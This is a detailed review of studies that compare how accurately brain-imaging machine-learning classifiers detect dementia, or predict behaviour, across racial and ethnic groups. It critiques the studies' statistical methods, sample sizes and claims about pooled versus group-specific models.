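HABS-HD, the Texas-based cohort, avoids the shortage of minority participants. In *Machine Learning Analysis Reveals Distinct Neuroimaging Biomarker Patterns Across Ethnic Groups*, Gibbs, Black and colleagues (2025) studied 2,950 of its participants, of whom 39% were Hispanic, 39% non-Hispanic White and 22% African American. They used a support vector machine to distinguish the 783 cognitively impaired participants from the rest. Its inputs were the thickness of the brain's outer layer, measures of how water moves along nerve fibers,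 and PET scans, including scans for tau, a protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease.

The AUC was 99.04% for Hispanic participants, 82.19% for White participants and 75.44% for African American participants. Group size can't explain this order, since the Hispanic and White groups were the same size.

The AUC of 99% for Hispanic people is hard to believe. In the earlier bell-curve model, an AUC of 75% means that impaired and unimpaired people average about 1.0 standard deviations apart, 82% means 1.3, and 99% means 3.3. The disease would have to produce a difference two and a half times as large in Hispanic brains as in White ones. Doctors' diagnoses also often disagree with brain changes, as the amyloid scans in ADNI showed, which limits how well any scan can predict them. A classifier that reproduces diagnoses of impairment almost perfectly from scans alone has probably picked up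 something other than the disease.

The simplest possibility is that the team tested the model on its own training data, where a flexible support vector machine can get an AUC close to 100%. Test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways, for example if a team uses all the participants to select the most useful measurements and only then splits them into training and test sets. Missing data may also explain the result. If some participants had no tau scan, and impaired Hispanic participants were more or less likely to have one than unimpaired Hispanic participants, the model could use the missing value to help predict the diagnosis.

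Gibbs and colleagues published these results as a conference abstract, with no validation method, confidence intervals or count of impaired people in each group. It is also unclear whether they trained one model or three, so a weak result for African American participants could come from a pooled model that fits them badly or from a group-specific model trained on only about 650 people.

The 7-point gap between White and African American participants is more plausible. If 27% of each group was impaired, as in the whole sample, and the scores came from people outside the training data, the margin of error would be about 3 points for the White AUC and 5 points for the African American AUC. The gap would then be somewhat larger than chance usually produces. But whatever inflated the Hispanic score could also have affected the other two.

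Gibbs and colleagues also ranked the inputs by their influence on the predictions. Tau in the posterior cingulate, a region toward the back of the brain, ranked first in every group. The second-ranked input was the thickness of a strip of the right temporal lobe for African American participants, the thickness of a different region for Hispanic participants, and frontal amyloid for White participants. They interpret this difference as a sign that the disease shows different patterns in each group. However, neighboring brain regions shrink together, so a model can use either with nearly the same result, and the second-ranked input can change from sample to sample within a single population.

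### Models applied to new populations

Charisis, Brandigampala and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Use of Machine Learning ADRD Indices to Diverse Neuroimaging Samples*, tested SPARE-AD, an existing index that a machine-learning model computes from a structural scan to measure how closely a person's pattern of brain shrinkage resembles that of Alzheimer's disease. They computed it for 6,700 scans from four American cohorts: the Framingham Heart Study, NACC, the Cardiovascular Health Study and the Northern Manhattan Study. They first applied harmonization, a statistical adjustment that removes differences between scanners from the measurements.

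People whose index gave them more than a 50% probability of early Alzheimer's-like shrinkage had about ten times the odds of cognitive impairment (odds ratio 10.4, 95% confidence interval 8.8 to 12.3). Charisis and colleagues report similar associations across racial and ethnic groups. This is good evidence that the index is informative about impairment in every group, but much weaker evidence about error rates, because two groups can have the same odds ratio and very different error rates. In the earlier cut-off example, the odds ratios for groups A and B are 11.6 and 12.0, although the model misses a larger share of group B's patients. An odds ratio of 10.4 is consistent with 70% sensitivity and 82% specificity, and also with 30% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

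A second index in the same study estimates how old a brain looks. Each extra year of apparent age was associated with a score 0.086 standard deviations lower on thinking and memory tests, but the association was not statistically significant in Hispanic participants. Charisis and colleagues suggest that older Hispanic people may have different underlying brain diseases. A smaller Hispanic sample could also have made the estimate too imprecise to reach significance. Below age 75, the results were more consistent across groups.

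In the second transfer study, *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a neural network that they had trained on scans from more than 200 sites and then adapted to Alzheimer's disease with 6,856 ADNI scans. Its AUC had been above 0.96 in four datasets from the United States, Canada and Australia. They then applied it, without retraining, to 722 Han Chinese participants at one Beijing hospital.

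The AUC for separating Alzheimer's patients from people with normal cognition was 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.883 to 0.940), a real but modest drop. Age seems to account for much of it. The Chinese participants were relatively young, averaging 66, and when Lu and colleagues selected a subset whose ages matched the original training data, the AUC rose to 0.962 (0.917 to 0.992). That subset was small, however, and the two intervals overlap.

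The network's default cut-off may not have transferred so well. Lu and colleagues chose a new one, 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in the Chinese data. At that cut-off, sensitivity was 95.2% and specificity 85.6%. Both figures are probably a little optimistic, since the team chose the cut-off using the same scans it used to calculate them. A cut-off of 0.5 would probably have detected fewer patients, and could not have detected more. Moving the cut-off is an easy way to correct for a shifted baseline, but it requires local patients with known diagnoses.

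The Chinese patients also had fairly advanced disease, which makes detection easier. They averaged 17.0 points on the Mini-Mental State Examination at the time of their scans, compared with 21.0 for the White dementia patients in the NACC and SCAN sample. Predicting which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's disease was harder. Of 124 people who started with MCI and had later visits, 57 developed the disease. The network had flagged 49 of them (86%) at the start, but it had also flagged 33 of the 67 who didn't progress during follow-up. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested erred in the opposite direction, labeling nearly all stable people correctly but missing many who declined.

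Neither transfer study contradicts the gaps in ADNI. Charisis and colleagues measured an association, and Lu and colleagues measured ranking and then refitted the cut-off, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted missed patients using the models' own decisions. Telling dementia from normal cognition is also easier than forecasting who will decline. A comparison between Beijing and North America mixes population with hospital, scanner, age and diagnostic practice, so it can't show how well the same network would work for Asian and White patients in one American clinic. Still, the two studies suggest that a classifier trained mostly on White brains is useful for other groups and that most of what it learns carries over.

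### Software in clinical use

The evidence is thinnest for the products that hospitals buy, which are the ones that affect patients. No company or independent team appears to have published accuracy by race for any brain-imaging software cleared for dementia in the United States.

Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, identified 24 AI devices for dementia that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized between 2015 and 2024. About four in five measure the volumes of brain structures. The team searched FDA summaries and journal articles for information on the people whose data were used to train and validate each device. Each type of source gave the racial or ethnic make-up of these people for at most one device, and make-up alone does not show how accurate a device is for each group.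 Carey reports in *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* that the team found no information about training or validation data for 12 of the 24 devices.

BrainSee, which the FDA authorized in January 2024, is better documented than most. It combines brain volumes from MRI with age, sex and two clinical test scores to estimate whether a person with memory-related MCI will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. The FDA's summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *BrainSee* page, describes a validation study of 198 patients that found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96%. The study included 178 White, 7 Black and 7 Asian patients. Only three of the Black patients progressed to dementia, so sensitivity in that group could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The FDA acknowledged that it didn't know whether the device performs equally well in patients who aren't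 White, and required a further study after the product went on sale. Darmiyan (2025), the manufacturer, announced that the FDA had approved the plan for that study in May 2025. The study will run for seven years, so full results may not appear until about 2032.

Hospitals have used AI for longer to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans, and one audit has compared such a tool's accuracy by race. *Sociodemographic biases in a commercial AI model for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Trang, Putman and colleagues, 2024) checked the tool against radiologists' readings of 9,736 consecutive scans in one health system. Overall sensitivity was 85% and specificity 94%. When the tool flagged a bleed, it was right for 66.7% of Black patients and 73.2% of other patients, a statistically significant difference.

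This measure, the positive predictive value, depends on how common bleeding is as well as on how well the tool works. A tool with identical sensitivity and specificity in both groups would produce the same two percentages if 11.8% of Black patients' scans and 15.4% of other patients' scans showed a bleed. The overall rate was 13.7%, so such a difference is quite possible. The significant differences in sensitivity that Trang and colleagues report in their abstract are between patients from more and less deprived neighborhoods, not between racial groups. They also report a positive predictive value of 95.4% for Hispanic patients, which must be a mistake, because the counts behind it add up to more scans than the tool flagged. Subtracting the non-Hispanic counts from the totals gives about 80%.

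The systematic review *Reporting of fairness and equity in regulator-cleared commercial AI for acute stroke* covered 13 studies of such CT tools. Only one, by Trang and colleagues, reported performance by race, and none described who was in the training data. HTERP, a Canadian panel that reviews health technologies, considered one of these products, RapidAI, and declined to recommend for or against it, citing gaps in the evidence on equity, clinical value and economic value.

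Regulators don't collect this information consistently for other devices either. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, across all medical fields, and finds race or ethnicity data in 26 of their summaries. Without those figures, a hospital can't tell whether a product was validated on patients like its own and would have to run its own audit.

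### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 77% for White patients and 67% for Black patients, as for groups A and B in the cut-off example. With the 1,490 White patients in the NACC and SCAN sample, an audit would need about 190 Black patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The sample has 147. Yuan and colleagues had only 7 Black patients for progression to Alzheimer's disease, and an audit with that few can reliably detect only a gap of about 50 percentage points. If it finds no significant gap, that is almost no evidence that the model performs equally well for both groups.

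With enough patients, an audit can establish that a model makes more errors for one group at a given cut-off in the sample tested. Finding the cause is harder, because a shifted baseline, too few training examples and noisier scans can all produce the same gap in sensitivity. Publishing the AUC, false-positive rate and false-negative rate for each group would help to identify a shifted baseline. An ordinary audit can't detect errors in the recorded diagnoses, because it treats them as correct when scoring the model.

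An audit of one model also can't show a hospital what to replace it with. A model trained only on Hispanic participants might have detected more of the Hispanic patients in ADNI, or fewer, since it would have had only 69 people to learn from. Only a direct comparison, like the one Ho and colleagues made with structural scans, can show which model does better.

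## Separate and pooled training on functional brain networks

Two research teams have trained separate models for different racial groups on functional MRI scans and compared them with models trained on a mix of groups. The first team predicted behavior and tested its models on the same Black and White participants. The second classified people as having normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's disease. It reported its pooled model's accuracy only for all groups together, which undermines its main conclusion about African American participants.

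### Predicting behavior in matched groups

*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) used two large American datasets. The Human Connectome Project (HCP) included 948 healthy adults aged 22 to 37, of whom 76% were White and 14% Black. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD) included 5,351 children aged 9 to 11, of whom 56% were White and 12% Black. The models predicted scores on measures such as memory, reading, grip strength, personality and behavior problems. The results therefore show how well connectivity models carry over between groups, but not how many patients a dementia classifier would miss.

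The team measured the functional connectivity between every pair of 419 brain regions, which gave 87,571 values per person. Their main algorithm, kernel ridge regression, predicts a person's score as roughly a weighted average of the training participants' scores, giving more weight to participants with similar connectivity. In both datasets, most of the people in that average are White, even when the prediction is for a Black participant.

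Li and colleagues paired Black test participants with White ones of the same age, sex, amount of head movement and actual score on the measure being predicted. In ABCD, paired children also came from the same study site and had similar brain sizes and similarly educated parents. The team also removed any variation in the connectivity data and the scores that these background variables could predict. In HCP, they did the same for schooling and income.

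Matching excluded many of the Black participants. In HCP, 28 of the 129 had no close match, and they were more often women, poorly educated or on low incomes. In ABCD, matching the 635 Black children produced only 192 to 301 pairs, depending on the measure. The results therefore describe Black participants who resemble the White participants in these datasets. The gap for other Black participants could be larger or smaller.

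### How the team measured accuracy

Li and colleagues used the predictive coefficient of determination (COD), which for each group equals

1 − (average squared error in the group's test participants) ÷ (variance of the scores in the training data)

A COD of 1 means perfect prediction. A COD of 0 is about what you'd get by guessing the average score for everyone, and a negative COD means the predictions are worse than that guess. Both groups' CODs have the same denominator, the variance across Black and White training participants together, so the group with larger errors always has the lower COD.

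The COD falls when a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low, but the more common measure, the correlation between predicted and actual scores, doesn't. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points. Predicting the mean for everyone gives a mean squared error of 100 and a COD of 0. A well-calibrated model whose predictions correlate at 0.3 with the real scores has a mean squared error of 91 and a COD of 0.09. If the model's predictions for one group are then shifted down by 3 points, the mean squared error in that group rises by 9 to 100 and the COD falls to 0, but the correlation stays at 0.3. The AUC has the same weakness when one group's baseline shifts.

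### Results of the model trained on everyone

In HCP, the model trained on the whole sample had a significantly higher COD for White participants on 42 of 51 measures and for Black participants on none. In ABCD, it predicted White children better on 20 of 36 measures and Black children better on 5. A linear algorithm gave similar results, predicting White participants better on 44 measures in HCP and 23 in ABCD, and Black children better on one measure in ABCD. When the team left the background variables in the data, predictions were better for White participants on 45 measures in HCP and 20 in ABCD, and better for Black children on 7 in ABCD.

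These counts overstate the evidence, because the models predicted most of the measures very poorly. Where a model predicts almost nothing, a difference in COD mostly reflects a shifted average or a wider spread of real scores in one group. Only 6 measures in HCP and 10 in ABCD were reliably predictable with a correlation above 0.15, and a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people. Of these measures, White participants had the higher COD on 5 of 6 in HCP (spatial orientation, grip strength, reading, cognitive flexibility and openness). In ABCD, White children had the higher COD on 4 of 10 and Black children on 1.

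In ABCD, the model underpredicted Black children's scores on tests of recall, attention and working memory more than it did White children's. It also tended to overpredict Black children's social problems, rule-breaking and aggression. Li and colleagues warn that diagnoses based on such predictions could produce more false positives for behavioral disorders among Black children.

They suggest that the model learned average scores typical of White participants, who dominate the training data. That can't be the full explanation in ABCD, because the Black and White test children had about the same actual scores. A model that gave everyone the typical White score would be wrong by about the same amount for both groups. The model must instead have predicted different averages for the two groups, based on something in the connectivity data that differs between them. One plausible explanation is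 that average scores differed between the groups in the unmatched training data, for example because of unequal schools, and the model learned to associate connectivity patterns more common among Black children with that group's scores.

### Changing who is in the training data

Li and colleagues then trained new models on Black children only, on the same number of White children, and on both in equal numbers. They did this only in ABCD because HCP had too few Black participants. The table shows the number of measures, out of 36, on which each group had a significantly higher COD.

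| Training data | White children better | Black children better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample (56% White, 12% Black) | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| White children only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Half Black, half White | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| Black children only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

The gap narrows as the share of Black children in the three smaller training sets rises. A gap can also narrow because predictions for White children get worse, but accuracy for Black children did improve with Black-only training. Li and colleagues list eight measures as examples, including picture vocabulary, working memory and overall cognition, on which the Black-only model predicted Black children better than the White-only and half-and-half models did. They found the same trend in the gaps when they used the correlation instead of the COD, so the narrowing can't be due entirely to average predictions moving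 closer to the true averages.

The half-and-half training set seems to have combined the other two sets, which would make it twice as large as either. If so, adding several hundred White children made the predictions for Black children worse on those measures. That would be hard to explain unless the relationship between connectivity and behavior differs somewhat between the groups.

Models trained only on Black children still predicted White children more accurately on half of the measures, so the racial mix of the training data can't be the only cause of the gap. Li and colleagues suspect, among other things, that the standard brain templates used to align the scans fit Black participants less well, because researchers built them mostly from White people's brains.

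The team also didn't report whether the Black-only model predicted Black children better than the whole-sample model, the comparison a hospital would care about most. It did compare the Black-only model with models trained on similarly small samples. On average, the Black-only model learned from roughly 440 children and the whole-sample model from about 3,700. With 87,571 connections per child, the much larger sample could easily outweigh the closer match to Black children. The whole-sample model had 20 gaps in favor of White children and the half-and-half model had 22, so a large, mostly White sample did about as well on this count as a small balanced one.

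### Whose brain patterns the pooled model learned

A model can predict one group better because it has learned a relationship between brain and behavior that holds mainly in that group. Li and colleagues tested for this in the whole-sample models. To find the pattern each model had learned, they calculated how closely the strength of each of the 87,571 connections tracked the model's predicted scores across the training participants. They then calculated how closely each connection tracked the real scores of the Black and White test participants separately, and correlated the learned pattern with each group's real pattern.

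White participants tended to have a larger advantage in accuracy on measures where the learned pattern was closer to the White pattern. This relationship was weak but appeared in both datasets. Some relationship was bound to appear, because a model that captures a group's real pattern will usually predict that group well. A small group's real pattern is also imprecise, and the more chance affects it, the less any model's pattern will resemble it, even if the underlying biology is the same in both groups.

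The Black-only and White-only models also differed from each other. The Black-only models associated stronger connectivity between part of the visual system and part of the limbic system (regions involved in emotion and memory) with worse scores on several tests, including recall, whereas the White-only models associated it with better recall. But with a few hundred children and tens of thousands of connections, two models trained on different samples of White children would also differ on many connections. Training such a pair would show how much difference to expect from chance.

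### Directed networks in the Texas cohort

The Texas-based HABS-HD cohort has over 1,000 people in each of three racial and ethnic groups, so it should be better for comparing models. *Modeling Causal Interactions Across Brain Functional Subnetworks for Population-specific Disease Analysis* used its scans to estimate how much activity in one brain system drives activity in another. Ordinary functional connectivity can't show this because it measures the correlation between two regions, which is the same whichever one drives the other.

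The team used a method called ICA-LiNGAM, which treats the activity of each region at a given moment as a weighted sum of the other regions' activity plus a disturbance of its own:

*x* = *Bx* + *e*

Here *x* lists the activity of the 132 regions, *e* lists their disturbances, and *B* is a 132-by-132 table of weights, each describing the influence of one region on another. To work out the directions of influence, the method assumes that the disturbances are independent and don't follow a bell curve. If region 1 drives region 2, then region 2's activity mixes both disturbances, while region 1's contains only its own. A mixture looks more like a bell curve than its ingredients do, so an algorithm can tell the two apart. The method then orders the regions so that influence runs only one way, which rules out loops.

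The team calculated each of the 110 links between brain systems, such as the visual system, the cerebellum and the brainstem, by averaging the weights from every region in one system to every region in the other.

The individual weights must be very imprecise, because the last region in the order can have 131 incoming weights and the scan has only 150 time points from which to estimate them. The estimated directions can also be distorted, because functional MRI measures blood oxygen rather than nerve signals, and blood flow responds at different speeds in different parts of the brain. Averaging over many regions removes some of this noise. A classifier can also use a number that differs between patients and healthy people even if that number doesn't measure a causal influence.

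The team trained a small neural network on the 110 numbers with five-fold cross-validation, first on everyone and then separately on each group. They also trained four standard algorithms on everyone. They defined high worry as a score of at least 60 on a standard worry questionnaire.

| Model | Trained and tested on | Accuracy, diagnosis | Macro-F1, diagnosis | Accuracy, high worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
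| Logistic regression | Everyone | 34.3% | 33.1% | 57.8% |
| Support vector machine | Everyone | 43.3% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| XGBoost | Everyone | 54.3% | 55.3% | 70.0% |
| Random forest | Everyone | 59.2% | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Neural network | Everyone | 72.0% | 73.4% | 84.7% |
| Neural network | White | 85.6% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Neural network | Hispanic | 73.1% | 74.2% | 88.4% |
| Neural network | African American | 70.5% | 70.9% | 87.6% |

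The F1 score for a diagnosis combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that diagnosis that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three diagnoses, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

### How far to trust the accuracies

The team didn't publish how many people in each group had each diagnosis, and without those counts the accuracies are hard to interpret. Of the 3,172 HABS-HD participants in *Social support and cognition in a racially and ethnically diverse cohort* (Rhoads, Neale and colleagues, 2026), 73% had normal cognition, 21% had MCI and 6% had dementia. A program that called everyone normal would be 73% accurate in that sample, slightly better than the pooled neural network. Its macro-F1 would be only 28%, however, so the neural network isn't simply calling everyone normal. The mix of diagnoses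 also depends on which scans a study requires. In *Establishing tau-PET cut-points for cognitive diagnosis with 18F-PI-2620 in a multi-ethnoracial cohort*, 83% of the 879 HABS-HD participants were cognitively normal and 3% had dementia.

The logistic regression result suggests that the team adjusted the mix of diagnoses. Trained on the natural mix, logistic regression would at worst classify nearly everyone as normal and score about 73%. It scored 34%, about what random guessing gives with three equally common diagnoses. The team may have given rare diagnoses more weight, or discarded people with normal cognition and MCI until the three classes were equal. If they discarded people, the study is much smaller than it looks, because only about 6% of the 3,840 participants, roughly 235 people, had dementia. Three equal classes would then hold about 700 people, perhaps 200 of them African American.

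The scores may also be too high. The team stopped training each network when its error on the validation participants stopped improving, and the final score seems to come from the same participants. Choosing the stopping point that suits the test participants inflates accuracy, more so when there are fewer of them. The group-specific models were each tested on only about a third as many participants as the pooled model, so this could explain part of their advantage.

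The worry results are especially surprising. If high and low worry were equally common, 84.7% accuracy would put the two groups about 2 standard deviations apart, by the formula Schnack and Kahn used for brain-scan classifiers. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a distance of only about 0.3 standard deviations, and Li and colleagues exceeded that correlation for just 6 of 51 measures in young adults. Directed networks may carry far more information about worry than ordinary connectivity carries about almost any other trait, but it seems more likely that the accuracy is inflated.

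### Do African American brain networks vary more?

The African American model was the only group-specific model to score below the pooled model on diagnosis (70.5% against 72.0%). The team concluded that brain networks in this group may be more heterogeneous, and therefore harder to model "under a shared representation", but their results don't support this.

The main problem is that 72.0% is the pooled model's accuracy for all participants, and its accuracy for African American participants could have been much higher or lower. The table gives three invented breakdowns that all produce the reported 72.0%.

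| | White | Hispanic | African American | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific models (reported) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| Pooled model, invented case 1 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 64.7% | 72.0% |
| Pooled model, invented case 2 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% | 72.0% |
| Pooled model, invented case 3 | 72.1% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 72.0% |

In case 1, African American participants gain about 6 points from a model trained only on their group. In case 2, they lose about 7 points. In case 3, separate training helps only White participants.

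The 76.8% is the average of the three group-specific accuracies, weighted by group size on the assumption that the team used all 3,840 participants. If they did, separate training raised overall accuracy by 4.7 points, so at least one group must have done better with its own model, but the results don't show which. The same is true of the worry task, where every group-specific model scored above the pooled average and the weighted average is 88.4%. The team concluded that race-specific modeling is "necessary" to capture the markers of chronic worry, but one of the three groups may have done just as well with the pooled model.

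The 1.5-point difference is also too small to interpret. With 1,066 participants, the margin of error around 70.5% is about 2.7 points, and with 200 it would be over 6.

Even a clearly lower score wouldn't show that the African American group is more heterogeneous. The group was the smallest of the three, so its model had the fewest people to learn from, and its patients may have had milder disease, noisier scans or less reliable diagnoses. The phrase "shared representation" also doesn't fit the evidence, because the low-scoring model learned only from African American participants. If their networks differed from those of other groups, we'd expect a separate model to help them. The model's low score might point to variety within the group, which is a different claim from a difference between groups and would need a different remedy.

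The worry results also count against the idea. They come from the same type of networks in the same cohort, and the African American model scored within 1.5 points of the other two. If African American participants' networks were more varied in general, they should be harder to use for both tasks, so the greater variety would have to be specific to cognitive decline.

The team also ranked the 110 links by their influence on the predictions and kept the top 11 for each group and condition. For MCI, four links appeared in all three groups' lists. Unrelated lists would share about 0.1 links on average, so the groups' models had a lot in common. Some of this overlap may arise only because certain links vary more than others in everybody.

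The team interpreted links that appeared in only one group's list as signs of different "regulatory" circuits, including closed loops. In Hispanic participants with Alzheimer's disease, for example, they describe a loop from the brainstem to the movement and touch areas, then to deeper regions and back. But their method rules out loops between regions in any one person, so a loop between systems can only come from averaging over regions or people. They say these differences don't imply inherent biological ones and may come from life experience and stress.

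Researchers can measure heterogeneity directly by taking equal numbers of people with the same diagnoses from each group and calculating how widely the 110 numbers vary around the average for each diagnosis. They could also see how fast accuracy rises as each group's training sample grows.

### Comparing two models on the same people

The team could find out which groups in the Texas cohort do better with their own model by scoring the separate and pooled models on the same held-out members of each group. This should need no new scans and little new computing, because five-fold cross-validation already produces a held-out prediction from the pooled model for every participant. The team would only have to score those predictions separately by group.

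Testing both models on the same people also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two models agree on 866 of the 1,066 African American participants and disagree on 200. The group-specific model is right for 115 of those 200 and the pooled model for 85, so the group-specific model is 2.8 percentage points more accurate. McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements, gives a p-value of about 0.03. With two separate samples of 1,066 people, the same difference would have a p-value of about 0.16.

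Training set size matters as well. A hospital choosing between the two models should compare them using their full training sets, because it will benefit from all the available data. A researcher who wants to know whether the groups' brain patterns differ should use training sets of equal size, as Li and colleagues did, because otherwise the larger sample can hide the difference. An experiment can include both comparisons by adding a third model, trained on a random mixed sample as large as the minority group.

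### Evidence that disease affects networks differently

Group-specific models should help most if Alzheimer's disease changes brain networks differently in different groups. The best-known evidence for this concerns the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together at rest. It includes the precuneus and the posterior cingulate, near the midline at the back of the brain. Alzheimer's disease usually weakens connections within this network.

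Misiura, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Race modifies default mode network connectivity in Alzheimer's disease*, scanned 78 people (47 White and 31 Black), 42 of whom had mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease. Among White participants, the impaired had weaker connectivity between the front and back of the default mode network. Among Black participants, this connectivity was about the same in healthy and impaired people, but connectivity between two areas at the back of the network was stronger in the impaired. Impaired participants in both groups had weaker connections to the hippocampus.

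Misiura, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Race modifies default mode connectivity in Alzheimer's disease*, extended the work to 137 people, 72 White and 65 Black. They related connectivity to cognitive scores and to amyloid and tau levels in spinal fluid, rather than comparing diagnoses. They tested whether these relationships differed by race for each of the 55 pairs among 11 regions and each of the three measures, for a total of 165 tests. Of these, 23 had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Ten remained after a correction designed to keep false findings to about one in ten.

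Worse cognition was associated with weaker connectivity between the precuneus and parts of the temporal lobe in White participants, but with stronger connectivity in Black participants. This would be a serious problem for a pooled classifier because it resembles the extreme case that Dwork and colleagues constructed, in which a high value indicates disease in one group and health in the other, and no linear model can be right for both. Misiura and colleagues warn that connectivity profiles based mainly on White patients may miss the disease in Black patients.

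The evidence for the reversal is weak, though. Only 10 of the Black participants had Alzheimer's disease. For four of the ten surviving results, the published estimate lies outside its own confidence interval, so some of the numbers must be wrong. Head movement can also create false differences in connectivity, and the limits on it were loose. The team excluded people whose heads shifted by more than 3 millimeters, turned by more than 3 degrees, or moved by an average of 3 millimeters or more between successive images, whereas Li and colleagues discarded individual images after movements of 0.2 or 0.3 millimeters. Misiura and colleagues did adjust for head movement, and found no significant difference in it between the racial groups.

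Schooling probably doesn't explain the differences, because the Black and White participants had about the same amount, 16 years on average. The differences also persisted after the team adjusted for high blood pressure, diabetes, two risk genes and visible damage to the brain's white matter.

Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. *Decoding the Disparity*, a doctoral dissertation by Misiura (2020), tested three connections against the same three measures in a separate cohort of 66 people. Of the nine tests, only the one for amyloid and connectivity between the frontal lobe and the back of the network reached a p-value of 0.05. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one of nine would do so about 37% of the time. The tests involving tau and cognition found nothing. Misiura notes that the cohort was too small, as she estimated she needed 118 people,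 and that it included no Black participants with Alzheimer's disease. The failure is therefore only mild evidence against the original finding.

A more damaging result comes from *Divergent Levels of Functional Connectivity Between Black Americans and Nonhispanic Whites*, a later attempt by the same researchers to replicate their earlier finding in a larger cohort. They found a marginally significant racial difference in the connection between the precuneus and the temporal pole, but Black participants with dementia had lower connectivity there, whereas the earlier study had found higher connectivity.

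A marginal result doesn't establish the new pattern either. HABS-HD includes functional MRI scans from over 1,000 Black participants, so it could provide a much stronger test of these connections, especially if researchers chose the connections and predicted the directions in advance.

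## Separate and pooled training on structural scans for dementia

Neither functional MRI study showed whether a minority group does better with its own model than with one trained on the full mixed sample. Ho and colleagues made this comparison with structural scans. Pooling made the classifier slightly more accurate for White participants but less accurate for Black and Hispanic participants, although each group contributed the same number of people. The loss is fairly convincing for Hispanic participants, but for Black participants it amounts to about five people out of 284, which could easily be chance.

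### A sample with equal groups

The sample has 852 people from the NACC and SCAN data, with 142 cognitively normal people and 142 dementia patients in each of three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). Only 142 Hispanic dementia patients were available, so every other subgroup was limited to that size. The sample therefore includes nearly all of the 147 Black dementia patients but fewer than one in ten of the 1,490 White dementia patients.

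Because the groups are equal in size, no majority can dominate the fit. Half of each group has dementia, so differences in how common it is can't move the cut-off either. Ho and colleagues also matched the groups on age and sex, but not on schooling, clinic, other illnesses or severity of dementia. Women make up 64% of every subgroup, and average ages range from 72.5 to 75.0 years.

The patients and healthy people were matched on average age, but ages vary more among patients (standard deviation 11.0 years) than among healthy people (6.6 years). The oldest patients therefore have few healthy counterparts of the same age, so the model may have learned to treat some effects of very old age as signs of disease.

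### Adjusting the volumes

Each tree in the XGBoost classifier applies a few yes-or-no tests to a person's 144 regional volumes, such as whether the left hippocampus is smaller than a certain size, and adds a small positive or negative amount to the person's score. The sum over all the trees gives the estimated probability of dementia. Because each test in a tree depends on the result of the one before, the model can learn that a small amygdala matters more when the hippocampus is also small, which a weighted sum of the volumes can't do.

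Before training, Ho and colleagues harmonized the volumes with ComBat-GAM, which estimates how much each scanner or site shifts a region's average volume and changes its spread, then removes those effects. The method allows volume to decline along a curve with age. The team also used it to align the healthy participants of the three groups with one another, and applied the same corrections to the patients. If healthy Hispanic participants had hippocampi 3% smaller than everyone else's, for example, the correction would add about 3% to the recorded hippocampal volume of every Hispanic participant, including the patients.

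*Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*, a study of autism, explains that researchers estimate these corrections from healthy people only because including patients could lead the method to remove part of the difference that the disease causes.

Aligning the groups should remove most of any baseline shift between them, but it has drawbacks. If the healthy Black volunteers already had some brain shrinkage, perhaps from high blood pressure, the correction would also enlarge Black patients' volumes and make more of them look healthy. It also makes the groups' scans more alike, removing information a flexible pooled model could have used to apply a different rule to each group. And a hospital would have to know each patient's race to apply the same correction.

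*Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* found that harmonizing a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets makes performance look better than it is, especially when each center contributes few people. If the team harmonized before splitting, all of its accuracies are probably a little high, but that wouldn't obviously favor pooled or separate training.

### Pooled and group-specific accuracy

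Ho and colleagues report results for these unadapted models twice, first on their own and then as the baseline for several remedies, including their own method, RegAlign. The two sets of figures differ slightly, probably because they come from separate sets of runs. The table uses the second set, which is more complete. The White error rates under pooled training and most of the false positive rates were calculated from the published figures.

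| Group tested | Balanced accuracy, pooled | Balanced accuracy, own-group model | False negative rate, pooled | False negative rate, own-group model | False positive rate, pooled | False positive rate, own-group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 84.9% | 83.1% | 11.5% | 17.9% | 18.7% | 15.9% |
| Black | 77.9% | 79.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Hispanic | 77.7% | 83.5% | 25.9% | 17.6% | 18.8% | 15.4% |

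In the first set, the pooled model reaches a balanced accuracy of 84.5% for White participants, and the own-group models reach 83.1% for White, 80.8% for Black and 83.7% for Hispanic participants. The gaps in false negative rates between White participants and the other two groups are also about 2 points smaller in this set, at 16.2 points for Black and 13.0 for Hispanic participants.

Half of each group has dementia, so balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. Out of 284 participants in each group, the pooled model correctly classifies about 5 more White participants than the White-only model, but about 5 fewer Black participants and 16 or 17 fewer Hispanic participants than the models trained only on those groups.

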